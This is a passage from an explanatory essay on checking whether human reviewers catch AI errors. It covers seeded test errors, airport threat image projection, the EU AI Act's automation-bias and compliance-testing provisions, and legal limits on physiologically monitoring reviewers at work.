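Requiring two different signals to agree would help somewhat. If a second alarm had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 39% of joint warnings would be right, but the pair would detect only about half of the lapses. In practice the mistakes would often coincide. For example, an easy output can both shorten the review and lower the reviewer's arousal.

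Because the same alarm is wrong five times out of six, it is a poor reason to reprimand someone. It could still be useful for deciding which outputs a colleague should recheck. Rechecking the 225 flagged outputs would cover 70% of the lapses, whereas rechecking 225 outputs at random would cover 22.5%.

### When people know about the test

Reviewers who know that software counts the documents they open can open them without reading them. If the software flags quick approvals, they can wait before approving. Both tricks make the record look better, but the review is no more careful. Seeded errors are harder to game because reviewers have to find something wrong, but they may learn to recognise the seeded errors.

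Airport security has long dealt with this problem. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and other prohibited items into images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Screeners see a message when they catch or miss a test item, or when they raise an alarm and no test item was present. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle back to earlier discussions of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

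The test items don't always look real. When screeners rated a representative sample of the images, they judged that 24% had visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. A screener may therefore catch a test item by noticing that the image looks odd. If someone caught 60% of realistic items but 90% of those with artefacts, their overall score would be 67%, which overstates how well they would find a real weapon.

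Test items also vary in difficulty with the angle of the object and what else is in the bag. Researchers who examined data from such systems recommended pooling many results before judging an individual screener, and using a large library of items that represents the threats screeners need to find. For AI review, the most realistic library would probably consist of errors that the AI made and someone discovered later.

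Inserting errors changes the reviewers' job as well as measuring it. If an AI gets one output in 100 wrong and the organisation seeds one more error per 100, reviewers see twice as many errors as before. Airports use test items partly because screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, and the immediate feedback tells screeners about mistakes they would otherwise never discover. But a catch rate from a month of seeding may not hold once the seeding stops, so an organisation that wants the benefit should keep inserting errors indefinitely.

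The measurement also has to keep seeded errors from doing harm. The software can block a seeded output as soon as the reviewer approves it, and tell them what they missed. The seeded errors must not train reviewers to dismiss real problems. If reviewers come to assume that every obvious fault is a test, they may flag it without finding out how it got there or whether the AI has made the same mistake elsewhere.

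### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also see a mismatch, because the provider must enable awareness but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which sets the workload and chooses the reviewers. That organisation has a separate duty to assign competent people.

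These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in education and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

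Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a weak requirement, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions did not prevent the bias. It is also hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proving the bias in a particular case can require knowing what the right decision would have been, which is often impossible. Deliberately inserting errors into a test lets the tester know the right decisions for those items, but not for the disputed case.

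Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether an organisation complies. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have heard about their tendency to overtrust AI and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can test whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs by observing them. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one may approve oversight that doesn't work. Tests provide direct evidence, but they need expertise, their results may not carry over to other settings, and they may need repeating when the AI or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by requiring a test when the checklist gives an unclear answer. For systems that could cause serious harm, a good checklist result does not seem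 enough reason to skip the test.

A test result is more useful if it shows why oversight failed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. The intervention conditions build on Sterz, Baum and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The table pairs each condition with a way to examine it when someone lets a seeded error through.

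| Condition | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | Experts can find the error with the same information |
| The overseer detects it | Logs or gaze, and questions about what the evidence showed |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Questions about what the evidence implies |
| The overseer is able to act | Skills, authority and willingness to override the AI |
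| Intervention is feasible | Time available and the cost of stopping the system |

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for describing who oversees what, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring showed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other, which measuring either person's eye movements would not have uncovered. The template does not establish that oversight works, and they list how to evaluate its effectiveness as an open question.

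### Limits on monitoring reviewers

Employers can already obtain headbands, earbuds and chest straps that record bodily signals. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025) mentions heart rate variability, skin response and breathing among these signals. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

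The ban can cover physiological monitoring. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limit it to inferences from biometric data, but define such data broadly enough to include eye tracking, heartbeats, brain activity and typing patterns. Whether the ban applies depends on what the system infers from these data. The table applies the guidelines to the measures of over-reliance. Some of these cases are uncertain, and the guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

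| Monitoring at work | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Scoring seeded errors or logging opened documents | Allowed, since it infers no emotion |
| Recording whether someone looked at a passage | Probably allowed, as the guidelines permit similar tracking of students in online exams |
| Detecting fatigue in pilots or drivers | Allowed, because fatigue counts as a physical state |
| Inferring attention from gaze or brain activity | Doubtful, as the guidelines prohibit emotion recognition systems that infer students' interest and attention |
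| Inferring stress or emotional arousal | Prohibited unless the medical or safety exception applies |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not protecting property or preventing fraud. An airline might be able to rely on it, but a bank that monitors people who review loan decisions probably could not. The exception does not permit general monitoring of stress, and an employer may not reuse data collected under it for other purposes, such as deciding on promotions.

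The boundary between a physical state and an emotion is also unclear. Langer and colleagues ask whether software may detect fatigue if the fatigue is a symptom of depression. An alarm for low arousal raises a similar problem, because the same signal might come from tiredness, boredom or calm. Calling the result a "vigilance score" would not necessarily exempt it from the ban.

The ban makes no exception for employees who consent, and people may find it hard to refuse their employer. Measures that fall outside the ban still have to comply with data protection law. In a 2022 case that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

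Seeded errors are less intrusive than sensors, but they still test people at work. An employer can announce that some outputs contain planted errors without revealing which ones. It can also agree with staff in advance on who will see individual scores and how long to keep them. If the aim is to learn which errors get through, reporting results by team is enough, and it gives people less reason to protect themselves by clicking on documents they do not read.
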